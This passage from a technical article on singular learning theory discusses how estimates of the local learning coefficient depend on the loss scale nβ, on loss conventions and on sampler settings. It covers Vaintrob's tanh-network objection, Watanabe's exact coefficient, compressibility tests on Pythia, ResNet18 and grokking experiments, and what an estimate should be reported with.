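Increasing n also brings L_n closer to the population loss, even when nβ is held fixed. Watanabe's Theorem 4 sets β = β0/log n with a fixed β0, so nβ grows without limit and the loss scale shrinks to zero. If nβ is instead held at 10 as n grows, then, leaving aside the effect of γ, the estimate tends to the volume exponent of the population loss at a scale of about 0.1. This exponent equals λ(w*) only if the volume law already holds at that scale.

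### An exponent that changes with the scale

The one-parameter loss w⁴ + 0.01w² shows how much the scale can matter. Its curvature at zero is positive (0.02), so its learning coefficient is ½. But the quadratic term is larger than the quartic only for |w| below 0.1, where the loss is below 0.0002.

Leave out the Gaussian term, write t = nβ, and substitute w = t^(−1/4)x. The density of x is then proportional to exp(−x⁴ − ax²), with a = 0.01√t, and integration by parts gives

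λ̂ = ½ − E[x⁴].

For small a, the quartic term dominates, so E[x⁴] and the estimate are both close to ¼. For large a, the quadratic term confines x near zero and the estimate approaches ½. The two terms balance at a = 1, which means nβ = 10⁴.

| nβ | n, if β = 1/log n | Loss scale | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 10³ | 9,100 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 10⁴ | 117,000 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 10⁵ | 1.4 million | 0.00001 | 0.45 |
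| 10⁶ | 17 million | 0.000001 | 0.49 |

These averages are exact, so better sampling would not bring the first rows closer to ½. A modest sweep over temperatures would not reveal the problem either, because the estimate moves only from 0.255 to 0.266 between nβ = 10 and nβ = 100, which looks like a plateau at ¼.

A coarse scale can also make the estimate too high. The loss w⁴/(w² + 0.01) behaves like 100w⁴ near zero, so its coefficient is ¼, but for |w| well above 0.1 the loss is close to w². At nβ = 10 the estimate is 0.45.

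### Why language-model studies leave 1/log n

The published values of nβ for language models are far below n/log n. For example, nβ was 10 for Pythia-6.9B and 1.77 in some Pythia-1B runs, which correspond to loss scales of 0.1 and 0.56. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 runs used β = 1/log n, which gave a loss scale of 0.0002.

The reason Chen and Murfet give is that SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. A short calculation suggests why. Along a direction of curvature h, SGLD is stable only if the step size ε is below 4/(nβh + γ), so a large nβ forces small steps. The update also multiplies minibatch noise by nβ, so the ratio of that noise's variance to the variance of the noise SGLD adds on purpose is proportional to ε(nβ)². If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ), this ratio still grows in proportion to nβ, and reducing nβ from 8,686 to 10 lowers it by a factor of 869.

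A small nβ also reduces two sources of error. An error of 0.001 in the reference loss changes the estimate by 0.01 at nβ = 10, compared with 8.7 at nβ = 8,686. For λ = 500, n = 10⁵ and U_n = 1, the random error from the dataset, U_n√(λβ/2) in Theorem 4, falls from 4.7 at β = 1/log n to 0.16 at nβ = 10. The disadvantage is lower resolution, since at nβ = 10 the estimate gives little information about structure that changes the loss by much less than 0.1.

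Chen and Murfet justify other temperatures on the grounds that Theorem 4 allows any β0. With n = 10⁵, nβ = 10 corresponds to β0 ≈ 0.0012. But the theorem describes a limit as n grows, and with a β0 that small, n must be very large to get near it. Reaching a loss scale of 0.0001 with the same β0 would take about 160 million samples.

### What counts as one sample

A language model predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and is trained on blocks of text called contexts, so n could count either tokens or contexts. Chen and Murfet treat a context of K tokens as one sample, so n counts contexts, and they define the loss of a context as the sum of its K − 1 prediction losses. This sum is a proper negative log-likelihood because the product of the model's next-token probabilities is the probability it assigns to the whole context, given the first token.

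Training code usually averages over tokens instead. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the summed loss is 1,023 times the average. The theoretical LLC is the same for both, because multiplying a loss by a constant only rescales ε in the volume law. The estimate can differ greatly, since nβ = 10 with the summed loss is the same setting as nβ = 10,230 with the averaged one. Here are three ways to apply β = 1/log n to the same 100,000 contexts:

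| One sample | Its loss | n | Factor multiplying the average token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A context | Sum over tokens | 100,000 | 8.9 million |
| A token | Loss on that token | 102 million | 5.5 million |
| A context | Average over tokens | 100,000 | 8,686 |

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so counting tokens as samples conflicts with the theory, but it changes the scale by less than a factor of two. Averaging the loss within each context while counting contexts as samples changes the scale by a factor of about a thousand. If the average token loss were w⁴ + 0.01w² near w*, the estimate would be 0.36 with this averaging and 0.50 under the other two conventions.

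Strong localization makes the discrepancy larger. When every curvature is far below γ/(nβ), the estimate is nearly proportional to nβ, so using the summed loss instead of the average multiplies the estimate by up to 1,023. For example, at nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction in which the average token loss has curvature 0.01 contributes 0.00017 to the estimate with the averaged loss and 0.13 with the summed loss. The error is worse if a program samples with one loss and computes the final difference with the other, because the estimate is then wrong by the full factor of 1,023.

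An averaged loss and a small nβ also limit how large a meaningful estimate can be. Pythia's tokenizer distinguishes about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of log 50,000, or 10.8 per token. If the trained model has a loss of 2, the loss can rise by only 8.8 before the draws predict worse than uniform guessing on average. At nβ = 10, that rise gives a λ̂ of 88. Even for a model with billions of parameters, a larger value would mainly show that the sampler had ruined the model's predictions. Published values of nβ and λ̂ are therefore hard to compare without knowing which loss they refer to.

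### Splitting text into modes

A coarse loss scale leaves some of the structure of text out of the estimate, and Chen and Murfet try to identify which. They fix a prefix length k and a continuation length l, and arrange the probabilities q(y|x) of every continuation y after every prefix x in a matrix with one column per prefix. They multiply each column by √q(x) to give common prefixes more weight. A singular value decomposition then expresses the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, called modes. Each mode links a weighted set of prefixes to a weighted set of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

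In the simplest mode, y always follows x and never follows anything else. The singular value is then the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability 1/10,000 has a singular value of 0.01.

Modes in real text are less clean but recognizable. Chen and Murfet decomposed word statistics from the Pile, a large text corpus, though without weighting the columns by frequency. One strong mode links prefixes such as "in response" and "in order" to the continuation "to". Others link phrases containing an open bracket to a closing bracket, or involve line breaks.

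Chen and Murfet next discard all modes beyond a cutoff χ. The result may contain negative "probabilities", so they replace it with the closest genuine distribution they can build from the retained modes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. They call this the effective true distribution, and it keeps the dominant patterns of the text but loses the rare ones.

Their main theorem bounds how much this replacement changes the LLC estimate. It involves four constants, which must hold everywhere the sampler goes:

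- A bounds the difference between the gradients of the two population losses, one for the true distribution and one for the effective one.
- B bounds the difference between the two losses themselves.
- M bounds how fast the minibatch gradient changes with w, and so bounds the curvature.
- Q bounds the size of the gradient of the training loss.

The proof runs one SGLD chain for each distribution, with the same starting point and the same added noise. At each step the difference in gradients pushes the chains apart by at most (ε/2)nβA. The pull towards w* brings them back together, and curvature may work against it, so the gap settles at no more than A/(γ/(nβ) − M). Multiplying by Q converts this distance into a difference in loss, and multiplying by nβ converts that into a difference between estimates. The losses also differ directly, both at the draws and at w*, which adds 2nβB. For a constant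 step size and sufficiently large datasets and minibatches, the two estimates therefore differ, with high probability, by less than about

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

### Testing the bound

Chen and Murfet check their hypotheses against the Pythia-6.9B settings, nβ = 10 and γ = 300. They take Q = 10 because gradient norms in recent training runs of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters stayed below 10 except for rare spikes. The bound requires M to be below γ/(nβ) = 30. If M is 20, the bound on the change is 10A + 20B, so the change is guaranteed to be less than 1 if A is below 0.05 and B is below 0.025.

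Nobody has measured A or B for a large model. Chen and Murfet argue that both should be small if the cutoff keeps enough modes. For example, a network with no capacity left to memorize rare pairs should have almost no gradient towards learning more of them. This is plausible for A at the end of training, but the condition has to hold throughout the sampled region, which includes parameters where the model is much worse.

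The condition on M is more troublesome because it keeps each quadratic direction's contribution below half its full value of ½. If the curvatures are far below 30, the theorem's guarantee applies to a quantity closer to a trace of the Hessian than to a learning coefficient.

The restriction may come from the proof, though. The proof allows for curvature driving the chains apart, which happens only where the loss curves downwards. In a valley with positive curvature h, the curvature helps pull the chains together, and the gap is at most A/(γ/(nβ) + h) for small enough steps. A sharper version of the theorem might therefore need to limit only negative curvature, and could then cover directions that contribute almost their full ½.

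Chen and Murfet also hope to explain why LLC estimation works for language models, since the trained parameter is unlikely to be a local minimum of the population loss. They suggest that it may be a minimum of the loss for the effective distribution, which contains only the patterns that the model has learned. They do not prove this, and there is a simpler reason the estimates stay positive. Suppose the loss at the trained parameter is 0.001 above its minimum along a direction of curvature 1. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, this excess subtracts only 0.0006 from that direction's contribution of 0.016. At nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1, the same excess would subtract many times more than the direction contributes.

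The idea that temperature controls which patterns count does not depend on the theorem. Suppose that a weight stores one rare pair of tokens, and that losing the pair raises the token loss by 10 whenever the pair occurs. If the pair makes up a fraction p of all predictions, losing it raises the average token loss by 10p. The sampler can change that weight freely if 10p is well below 1/(nβ). This holds for pairs much rarer than one in 100 predictions at nβ = 10, but only for pairs much rarer than one in 87,000 at nβ = 8,686. Chen and Murfet note that empirical work on transformers has so far varied β mainly to find workable sampler settings.

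### A network that learns zero

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob draws a more radical conclusion from the dependence on scale. Vaintrob accepts that λ̂ measures the size of a low-loss region at a chosen scale, but denies that at realistic scales it mainly reflects the geometry of a singularity. Vaintrob's exceptions are highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic models, and models with around 20 parameters or fewer.

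The argument uses a network with one input, one output and 128 hidden units,

f(x) = Σ a_i tanh(b_i x),

which has 256 parameters. The inputs are standard normal and the target is the zero function. Vaintrob computes the population loss directly by numerical integration, so there is no dataset, and the only scale is the inverse temperature that multiplies the loss, written nβ here.

If every output weight a_i is zero, the network outputs zero whatever its input weights b_i are. The 128 input weights are then free to vary, and each of the 128 output weights should add ½ to the learning coefficient. Vaintrob therefore took the coefficient to be 64.

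To find out when an estimate could reach 64, Vaintrob expands f in Hermite polynomials, which form an orthonormal basis for functions of a standard normal variable. The loss is then proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients of these polynomials, or modes. Since tanh is odd, only odd modes appear. For random input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of the k-th mode falls off roughly like exp(−π√k). The rate π is twice the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh becomes infinite.

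A mode whose squared coefficient is far below 1/(nβ) has almost no influence on the posterior. About (log nβ)²/(2π²) odd modes have squared coefficients above 1/(nβ), and each can add at most about ½ to the estimate. At nβ = 8,686, that is roughly four modes, so the estimate can reach at most about 2. For all 128 odd modes to matter, nβ would have to be around 6 × 10²¹.

Vaintrob conjectures that the estimate is proportional to the number of relevant modes and so grows as the square of log nβ. The free energy would then grow as (log n)³, whereas in Watanabe's expansion it is linear in log n. In a sampling experiment over a range of temperatures, the estimates grew roughly quadratically in log nβ, but Vaintrob cautions that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable and that the measurement could be flawed.

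### The coefficient is not 64

Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, replied that the true coefficient is far below 64. The exact value has been known for years. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives it for a tanh network with H hidden units, one input and one output that learns the zero function:

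λ = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2), where r is √H rounded down.

For H = 128, r is 11 and λ = 260/46 ≈ 5.65.

Kurumadani's upper bound, which equals the exact coefficient for networks with one input, confirms the figure and helps to explain it. When the input weights are small, the Taylor series of tanh turns the network's output into a sum of odd powers of x, in which the terms with higher powers are much smaller. The calculation allocates the 128 input weights to these powers in order, with 1 for x, 3 for x³, 5 for x⁵ and so on, and 2λ is the number of powers covered, including any fraction. The first eleven powers use 121 weights. The remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the twelfth, so 2λ = 11.30 and λ = 5.65.

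Vaintrob's argument left out the region where all the input weights are small. Shrinking 128 weights together reduces the volume they occupy, but it suppresses the higher powers of x so strongly that the output weights can vary over a much wider range, which more than makes up for the lost volume.

However, Watanabe shows that 64 is the coefficient of the same network when the input weights are fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained. It is also the local coefficient at almost every parameter with all a_i = 0. If the input weights are non-zero and differ in absolute value, the 128 functions tanh(b_i x) are linearly independent, so the loss near such a parameter is quadratic in the output weights and λ(w*) = 128/2. The value 5.65 is the global coefficient, which comes from the most degenerate minimizers.

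The difference remains large in wide networks with many inputs and outputs. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe's formula gives a coefficient of 500,000 with fixed input weights and at most about 13,737 when both layers are trained. These figures apply in the limit where n is much larger than the number of hidden units, but they don't show how much larger n has to be.

### What survives

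Vaintrob accepted the correction but replied that the fundamental problem remains, because the free energy does not reach its asymptotic form until the dataset is extremely large. With the correction, the required size depends strongly on the width. An estimate of 5.65 needs about 12 odd modes, and by the decay rule above, the twelfth starts to matter at an nβ of a few million, far below 6 × 10²¹. With 10,000 hidden units, the coefficient is 50, which needs about 100 odd modes and an nβ of about 2 × 10¹⁹. These figures ignore constant factors. If the squared coefficients were a hundred times larger, the required nβ would be a hundred times smaller.

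The gap for the global coefficient of the 128-unit network is therefore much smaller than Vaintrob first thought. At nβ = 8,686, the rule allows an estimate of about 2, which is roughly a third of the coefficient if that is 5.65, rather than the thirtieth it would be if the coefficient were 64. The objection still holds for much wider tanh networks.

It also holds for the local coefficient, which λ̂ is supposed to estimate. At a typical parameter with zero output weights, λ(w*) is 64, but an estimate at any feasible nβ would be many times smaller, so the limit is mathematically correct but doesn't predict what the sampler will find.

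Gerraty also disputed how far the example generalizes. In a two-layer linear network, the coefficient stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, and Gerraty cites results by Miki Aoyagi showing that it is similarly independent of width for some ReLU networks. For example, if a linear network has one input and one output and the true function is zero, the excess loss is proportional to (Σ a_i b_i)², and the coefficient is ½ for any number of hidden units. With 128 hidden units, standard normal weights as the prior and inputs of unit variance, the exact average at nβ = 10 is already 0.4996. Width alone therefore does not make the required dataset astronomically large.

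The most extensive evidence that λ̂ recovers known coefficients comes from deep linear networks. The linear case was already among Vaintrob's exceptions, so accurate estimates there do not show that estimates for a network with tanh or similar activations are close to its theoretical LLC.

Vaintrob still expects singularities to matter in realistic models, at fairly coarse loss scales and in low-dimensional parts of the network, such as the few Fourier modes that small networks use to learn modular addition. One can look for them by repeating the estimate over several powers of ten in nβ, with long enough chains at each value. An estimate that keeps growing like (log nβ)² would fit Vaintrob's account, in which weaker and weaker modes become relevant. A plateau would mean the volume follows a single power law over that range of losses, though the exponent could still change at a finer scale,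 as it does for w⁴ + 0.01w².

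## Reading the number as effective dimension or description length

In a regular model with d parameters, the learning coefficient λ is d/2, so people often call 2λ the effective number of parameters. The name is accurate in the limited sense that a singular model with coefficient λ and a regular model with 2λ parameters have the same volume exponent and the same log n term in the free energy. If the truth is realizable, a Bayesian learner also has the same leading error, λ/n, in both, but the models may differ in every other way.

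### Why counting flat directions fails

Skalse (2023) sketches the usual intuition in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A network with ten parameters has nine effective parameters if it lies in one valley of constant loss, and eight where two such valleys cross. The table applies this rule at the origin of some simple losses.

| Loss | Parameters | Flat directions | Parameters minus flat directions | 2λ |
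|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| w1², with w2 idle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w1²w2² | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| w1²w2⁴ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The rule works when the minimizers form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves it. It fails where two valleys cross, because moving along both at once raises the loss. It also fails for the loss w⁴, which has a single minimizer and no flat direction but still counts as half a parameter.

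*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives two cases where counting gives the correct λ. The first is a network replaced by its first-order expansion in the weights, for which λ is half the rank of the Fisher matrix. The second is a two-layer network with squared activations that learns addition modulo a prime p. Each of its K hidden units has 3p weights, and a unit's input and output weights can be rescaled against each other without changing the function. For a generic solution, the paper derives λ = K(3p − 1)/2, which is half the parameter count after subtracting one direction per unit. If the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units, K in this formula is the number in use.

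Twice the estimate, 2λ̂, is an effective number of parameters at one loss scale. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1,863,690 weights on MNIST and obtained estimates of about 1,000, so 2λ̂ is about 2,000. Their chains were too short to detect curvatures much below 0.05. If the loss is roughly quadratic, about 2,000 directions have curvature above that level, and the other 1.86 million may be flat or slightly curved.

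### Bits per halving

The volume law also allows a reading in bits. Picking out a region that fills a fraction v of the ball around w* takes −log2 v bits, since each bit halves the remaining possibilities. The parameters within ε of the minimum loss have volume V(ε) ≈ cε^λ when the multiplicity m is 1. Halving the tolerance therefore costs

log2 [V(ε)/V(ε/2)] ≈ log2 2^λ = λ bits.

The constant c cancels. With λ = 5, each halving of the tolerance shrinks the region to 1/32 of its size. For a regular model with 100 parameters, λ = 50, so each halving adds 50 bits, or half a bit per parameter, because halving the tolerance on a quadratic loss narrows the region by a factor of √2 in each direction. If m is above 1, the number of bits added per halving approaches λ only slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

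The same exponent determines how many bits a model needs to describe a dataset. Suppose a sender and a receiver share the model, and the sender first transmits a parameter with excess loss ε and then the data, encoded with that parameter. In natural units (one nat is 1.44 bits), the error in the parameter adds about nε to the length of the data, and specifying the parameter costs λ log(1/ε) plus a constant. The sum

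nε + λ log(1/ε)

is smallest at ε = λ/n. A finer description would cost more than it saves. Putting ε = λ/n into the second term gives λ log n nats, or λ log2 n bits, plus terms that do not grow with n.

At n = 10⁵, log2 n is 16.6, so the leading term of the description length is 83 bits for λ = 5 and 830 bits for the regular model with 100 parameters, or 8.3 bits per parameter. If V(ε) is exactly ε^λ, the remaining terms subtract about 4 bits from the first total and 210 from the second. Doubling the dataset adds 5 bits in the first model and 50 in the second, whatever the constants.

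A Bayesian code has the same leading cost without transmitting a parameter at all. It encodes the data with the marginal likelihood, so its length in nats is the free energy, and λ log n is the price of not knowing the best parameter in advance. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved the corresponding result for two-part codes. For a realizable truth and a finite set of outcomes whose probabilities stay away from zero, they constructed a code whose excess length over the ideal code is

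λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

Their code gives the shortest names to distributions that occupy the most parameter volume.

The preferred solution can therefore depend on the amount of data. Suppose one minimum has λ = 5 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.001. Ignoring constants, the first gives the shorter code until 0.001n exceeds 45 log n, which happens at about 600,000 samples.

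### Using an estimate instead of λ

Going from λ to λ log2 n assumes that the volume follows a single power law from a tolerance of order one down to 1/n. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, but only because it lets n grow and includes every departure from the power law in the bounded term. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the resulting errors at finite data can be very large for networks with many parameters.

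At finite scale, λ̂ still approximates the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the loss tolerance is halved, for tolerances near λ̂/(nβ). This is because λ̂ is a weighted average of the volume curve's local exponent. The volume here is defined by the training loss and weighted by the Gaussian around w*. A negative estimate can't be read this way, because the sampled region then contains points with lower training loss than w*.

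Calculating the total number of bits needed to go from one scale to a finer one requires estimates at many scales. With t = nβ and the smoothed volume Z(t), λ̂ is the negative slope of log Z against log t, so the total is the area under λ̂ plotted against log2 t. For the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² without a Gaussian term, the exact total from nβ = 10 to nβ = 10⁶ is 5.8 bits. Over this range nβ doubles 16.6 times. Multiplying 16.6 by the estimate at nβ = 10 gives 4.2 bits, and multiplying it by the true coefficient, ½, gives 8.3 bits.

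### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether networks with higher estimates are harder to compress. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. Their main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to an evenly spaced grid. For each checkpoint they chose the range of the grid that gave the lowest loss, then found the smallest number of grid intervals, n_q, that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

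Their argument for a link compares volumes. A grid cell of side h in d dimensions has volume h^d, which should not exceed V(ε). This gives a requirement of

(λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits per weight,

plus smaller terms. But a cell can have the right volume and the wrong shape. If the loss is w1² and w2 is idle, the low-loss region is a strip, and a square cell fits only if its side is about √ε. That takes ½ log2(1/ε) bits per weight, twice what the formula gives. An evenly spaced grid wastes bits on the idle weight.

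| Method | Relation to λ̂ across checkpoints | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, range chosen for lowest loss | Required n_q rises linearly, R² of 0.98 or more | Fits cover selected ranges of checkpoints; the method failed at step 90,000 for the 14M and 70M models |
| Quantization, range set by the largest weight | Required n_q rises | Worse linear fits |
| Low-rank factorization of some layers | The model tolerates less compression as λ̂ rises | Levels off late in training for the 6.9B model |
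| Gaussian noise proportional to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls | |
| Gaussian noise of equal size for all weights | No simple relation | Probably affected by changing weight sizes |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Not compared | Loss curves too rugged |

Urdshals and colleagues regard the quantization result as an independent check on LLC estimates for models whose true coefficients are unknown. The result is evidence that λ̂ orders checkpoints sensibly, but it is confounded with training time. Except in the smallest models, λ̂ and the required n_q both rise smoothly during training, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. A stronger test would compare networks that have different estimates at the same training step.

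At these settings, ordinary curvature could also explain why checkpoints with high λ̂ are harder to quantize, even if the loss has no degeneracy beyond the quadratic kind. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction contributes half its full value to λ̂ when its curvature is 10. If most curvatures are far below 10 and the sampler equilibrates, λ̂ is about 0.05 times the trace of the Hessian. Rounding the weights to a grid of spacing Δ raises a quadratic loss by about Δ²/24 times the same trace.

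The volume argument predicts that the logarithm of n_q is linear in λ, but the published fits use n_q itself. Curvature alone, with a fixed range of weights, would make n_q proportional to the square root of λ̂. Over a narrow range, all three relationships can look like straight lines, so the form of the fit does not distinguish between them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about absolute code lengths. At a tolerance of 0.5, log2(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives the whole model a code length of λ̂ bits. The estimates are in the hundreds, which averages to less than a millionth of a bit for each of the 6.9 billion weights. Even a grid with three values needs 1.6 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistically low estimates among the problems with current practice.

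### ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, varying one SGD setting at a time. They used the estimator to compare the resulting networks.

| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
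| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Each configuration had five runs with different random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. The patterns for learning rate and batch size also held in repeat experiments with a momentum of 0.9. In a separate experiment on MNIST with 80 training runs per optimizer, entropy-SGD gave lower estimates than SGD, as expected, because entropy-SGD minimizes a local free energy.

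The number of passes over the data may confound the batch-size result. After 100,000 steps, a network trained with batches of 16 has seen each image 32 times, while one trained with batches of 1,024 has seen it 2,048 times. If λ̂ rises with training, as it does in most of the Pythia models, the extra passes may explain some of the difference. The learning-rate result is harder to explain this way, since networks with low learning rates train more slowly and still gave higher estimates.

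Lau and colleagues have no true coefficient against which to calibrate their ResNet18 estimates, so they compare only estimates made with the same sampler settings. For each set of experiments, they chose the settings in one calibration run and used them for every checkpoint and seed. The settings differed between sets, with chains of 2,500 steps for the batch-size runs and 3,000 for the other two sets. Their conclusions therefore concern the order of the curves within a set.

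### Simple functions with a high λ

Singular learning theory would explain why neural networks generalize if training favours a low learning coefficient λ and a low λ means a simple function. Skalse disputes that a low λ means a simple function, because λ depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and one can design a map that gives complicated functions more parameter volume than simple ones.

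Skalse's example is a fourth-degree polynomial with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argues that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than simpler functions because there are more ways to vary its parameters.

A direct calculation does not support this. With enough distinct inputs, the excess loss is a positive definite quadratic form in the errors of the five polynomial coefficients. Each error contributes ½ to λ, whether or not the true coefficient is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. With Skalse's single data point, the loss depends only on the polynomial's value there, and λ is ½ at every exact fit.

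The general objection is still correct, and Lau and colleagues supply an example that works. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f2(x),

where f1 is a simple function, such as the identity, and f2 is a random lookup table. If f1 is the truth, the error near w = 1 is proportional to 1 − w⁸ ≈ 8(1 − w). The loss is quadratic in 1 − w, so λ = ½. If f2 is the truth, the error near w = 0 is proportional to w⁸, the loss to w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16.

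If the loss is exactly the squared factor, a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ admits 32 per cent of all values of w around the random table but only about 0.001 per cent around the identity. At n = 10⁵, the leading term of the model's description length is 1 bit for the table and 8.3 bits for the identity. The table needs fewer bits because it is already contained in the architecture, which the sender and receiver share.

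Lau and colleagues distinguish complexity relative to a model, which the LLC measures, from model-independent complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that computes a function. They concede that a preference for low LLC does not by itself explain a preference for simple functions. They suspect that the two kinds of complexity are more closely related in neural networks, whose weights act more like source code than like a setting that selects among ready-made functions, but they offer this as a direction for research.

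In the discussion under Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet says he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but not why neural networks generalize on natural data. For a single network drawn from the posterior, answering the second question means explaining why λ and the singular fluctuation ν are both small. Skalse accepts this account of the disagreement and also expects low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but would study the map from parameters to functions directly.

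### Changes in λ̂ during training

Grokking offers some of the clearest evidence that λ̂ can track what a network learns. A network that groks fits its training data early and starts to generalize much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* measured λ̂ during training over 100 seeds of the squared-activation network, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. The estimate, which used only training data, rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy stayed almost constant. The paper interprets this as a move from a memorizing solution to a less complex one that generalizes.

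The trace of the Hessian followed nearly the same course as λ̂ until the end of the transition, so λ̂ added little to ordinary curvature during grokking. Afterwards, λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the trace rose. Accuracy had saturated by then, and the paper attributes the further fall in λ̂ to weight decay simplifying the weights without changing the learned classifier. A falling λ̂ can therefore accompany a change in what the network computes or only a change in how its weights represent the same computation.

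Growing confidence can have the same effect. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every correct label probability p. Suppose also that increasing one weight raises the log-odds of the correct label at unit rate on half the examples and lowers them at unit rate on the other half. The curvature along that weight is p(1 − p). With a threshold γ/(nβ) of 0.01, the weight's contribution to λ̂ falls from 0.45 at p = 0.9 to 0.25 at p = 0.99 and 0.05 at p = 0.999, even though every predicted label stays the same.

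In the grokking study, the final estimate grew linearly with the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to generalize on the same task. This agrees with the formula K(3p − 1)/2 and illustrates that complexity is relative to a model. A wider network's higher estimate therefore doesn't imply that it has learned a more complicated rule for addition.

Other researchers use λ̂ to detect the formation of circuits, which are groups of weights that each carry out one identifiable computation. Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the estimate changed sharply as transformers acquired particular algorithms. Such a change is evidence for a circuit only if λ̂ changes less in comparable runs where no circuit forms. The comparison also needs many seeds, since a single run may be atypical.

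One can locate a change by letting the sampler vary only some of the weights. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found a limit to this approach in a small network that had grokked. The sampler converged for the whole network and for one block of it, but gave negative estimates when restricted to a single direction. Networks trained with SGD and those trained with AdamW had the same order of degeneracy in the direction studied, where the loss grows like w⁶, but their estimates for the block differed by a factor of thirty. The difference came from the bulk of the block's weights, so a large change in a block's estimate does not necessarily mean that the kind of degeneracy in the direction of interest has changed.

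Spectral methods try to avoid sampling. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) infer degeneracy from the singular values of a layer's activations and the eigenvalues of its gradient covariance. In deep linear networks, one of these quantities matched the number of degenerate directions, up to four. On a network that had learned sparse parity (whether an odd number of certain input bits are on), estimating the LLC took roughly 130 to 300 times as much computation as these methods.

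They also tested λ̂ on 14 reduced-rank regressions with known learning coefficients between 9 and 25. The estimates averaged 99 per cent of the true values, but they had tuned the sampler against those values. The rank correlation between λ̂ and the true values was 0.98. The product of the hidden width and the true rank, which requires no sampling, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with them, so ranking these models accurately is weak evidence that a method measures degeneracy.

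In transformers that had learned modular addition, the smallest gradient eigenvalue fell by about 18 orders of magnitude across widths from 32 to 256, while λ̂ stayed roughly flat. At width 128, nine times as much sampling reduced the standard deviation of λ̂ between seeds only from 80 to 76, so most of that spread came from training. Shirodkar and Narayanan conclude that the spectral quantities distinguish between widths that λ̂ does not. But nobody knows the true coefficients of these networks, and the sampler settings were chosen separately for each width, which weakens any comparison of the estimates.

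The localization threshold can also explain such disagreements. A curvature far below γ/(nβ) contributes almost nothing to λ̂, so it can fall by many more orders of magnitude without a measurable effect. The spectral quantity still changes because it measures how nearly flat the direction is, while λ̂ measures how much the direction restricts the posterior at the chosen scale.

### What to report with an estimate

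A reader can interpret λ̂ only with the following information beside it.

| Report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The loss, its units, and whether it sums or averages over tokens | Rescaling the loss has the same effect as changing nβ |
| n and β, or at least nβ | Sets the loss scale |
| γ, its convention, and the size of the weights | Determines which directions the Gaussian suppresses |
| The reference loss and the data used to compute it | nβ multiplies any error in it |
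| Sampler, preconditioner, step size, minibatch size, number and length of chains, discarded draws | A short chain misses shallow directions |
| Which weights the sampler varied | Estimates for a block and for the whole network answer different questions |
| Loss traces, and estimates at other values of nβ and γ | Reveal drift and show whether there is a plateau |
| Spread across chains and across training seeds, separately | More sampling reduces only the first |
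| The number of runs removed, with reasons | Removing only negative estimates biases the average upwards |

For the 6.9B model in the Pythia study, Urdshals and colleagues report nβ = 30, γ = 300, contexts of 2,048 tokens, a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and four chains of 100 steps. They computed the reference loss from eight batches of 32 contexts. A reader can use these details to estimate how much error the reference loss adds to λ̂. If the loss varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the reference loss has a standard error of 0.025, which adds an error of about 0.75 to λ̂. That is negligible for an estimate in the hundreds, but at nβ = 8,686 the same 256 contexts would give an error of about 217.
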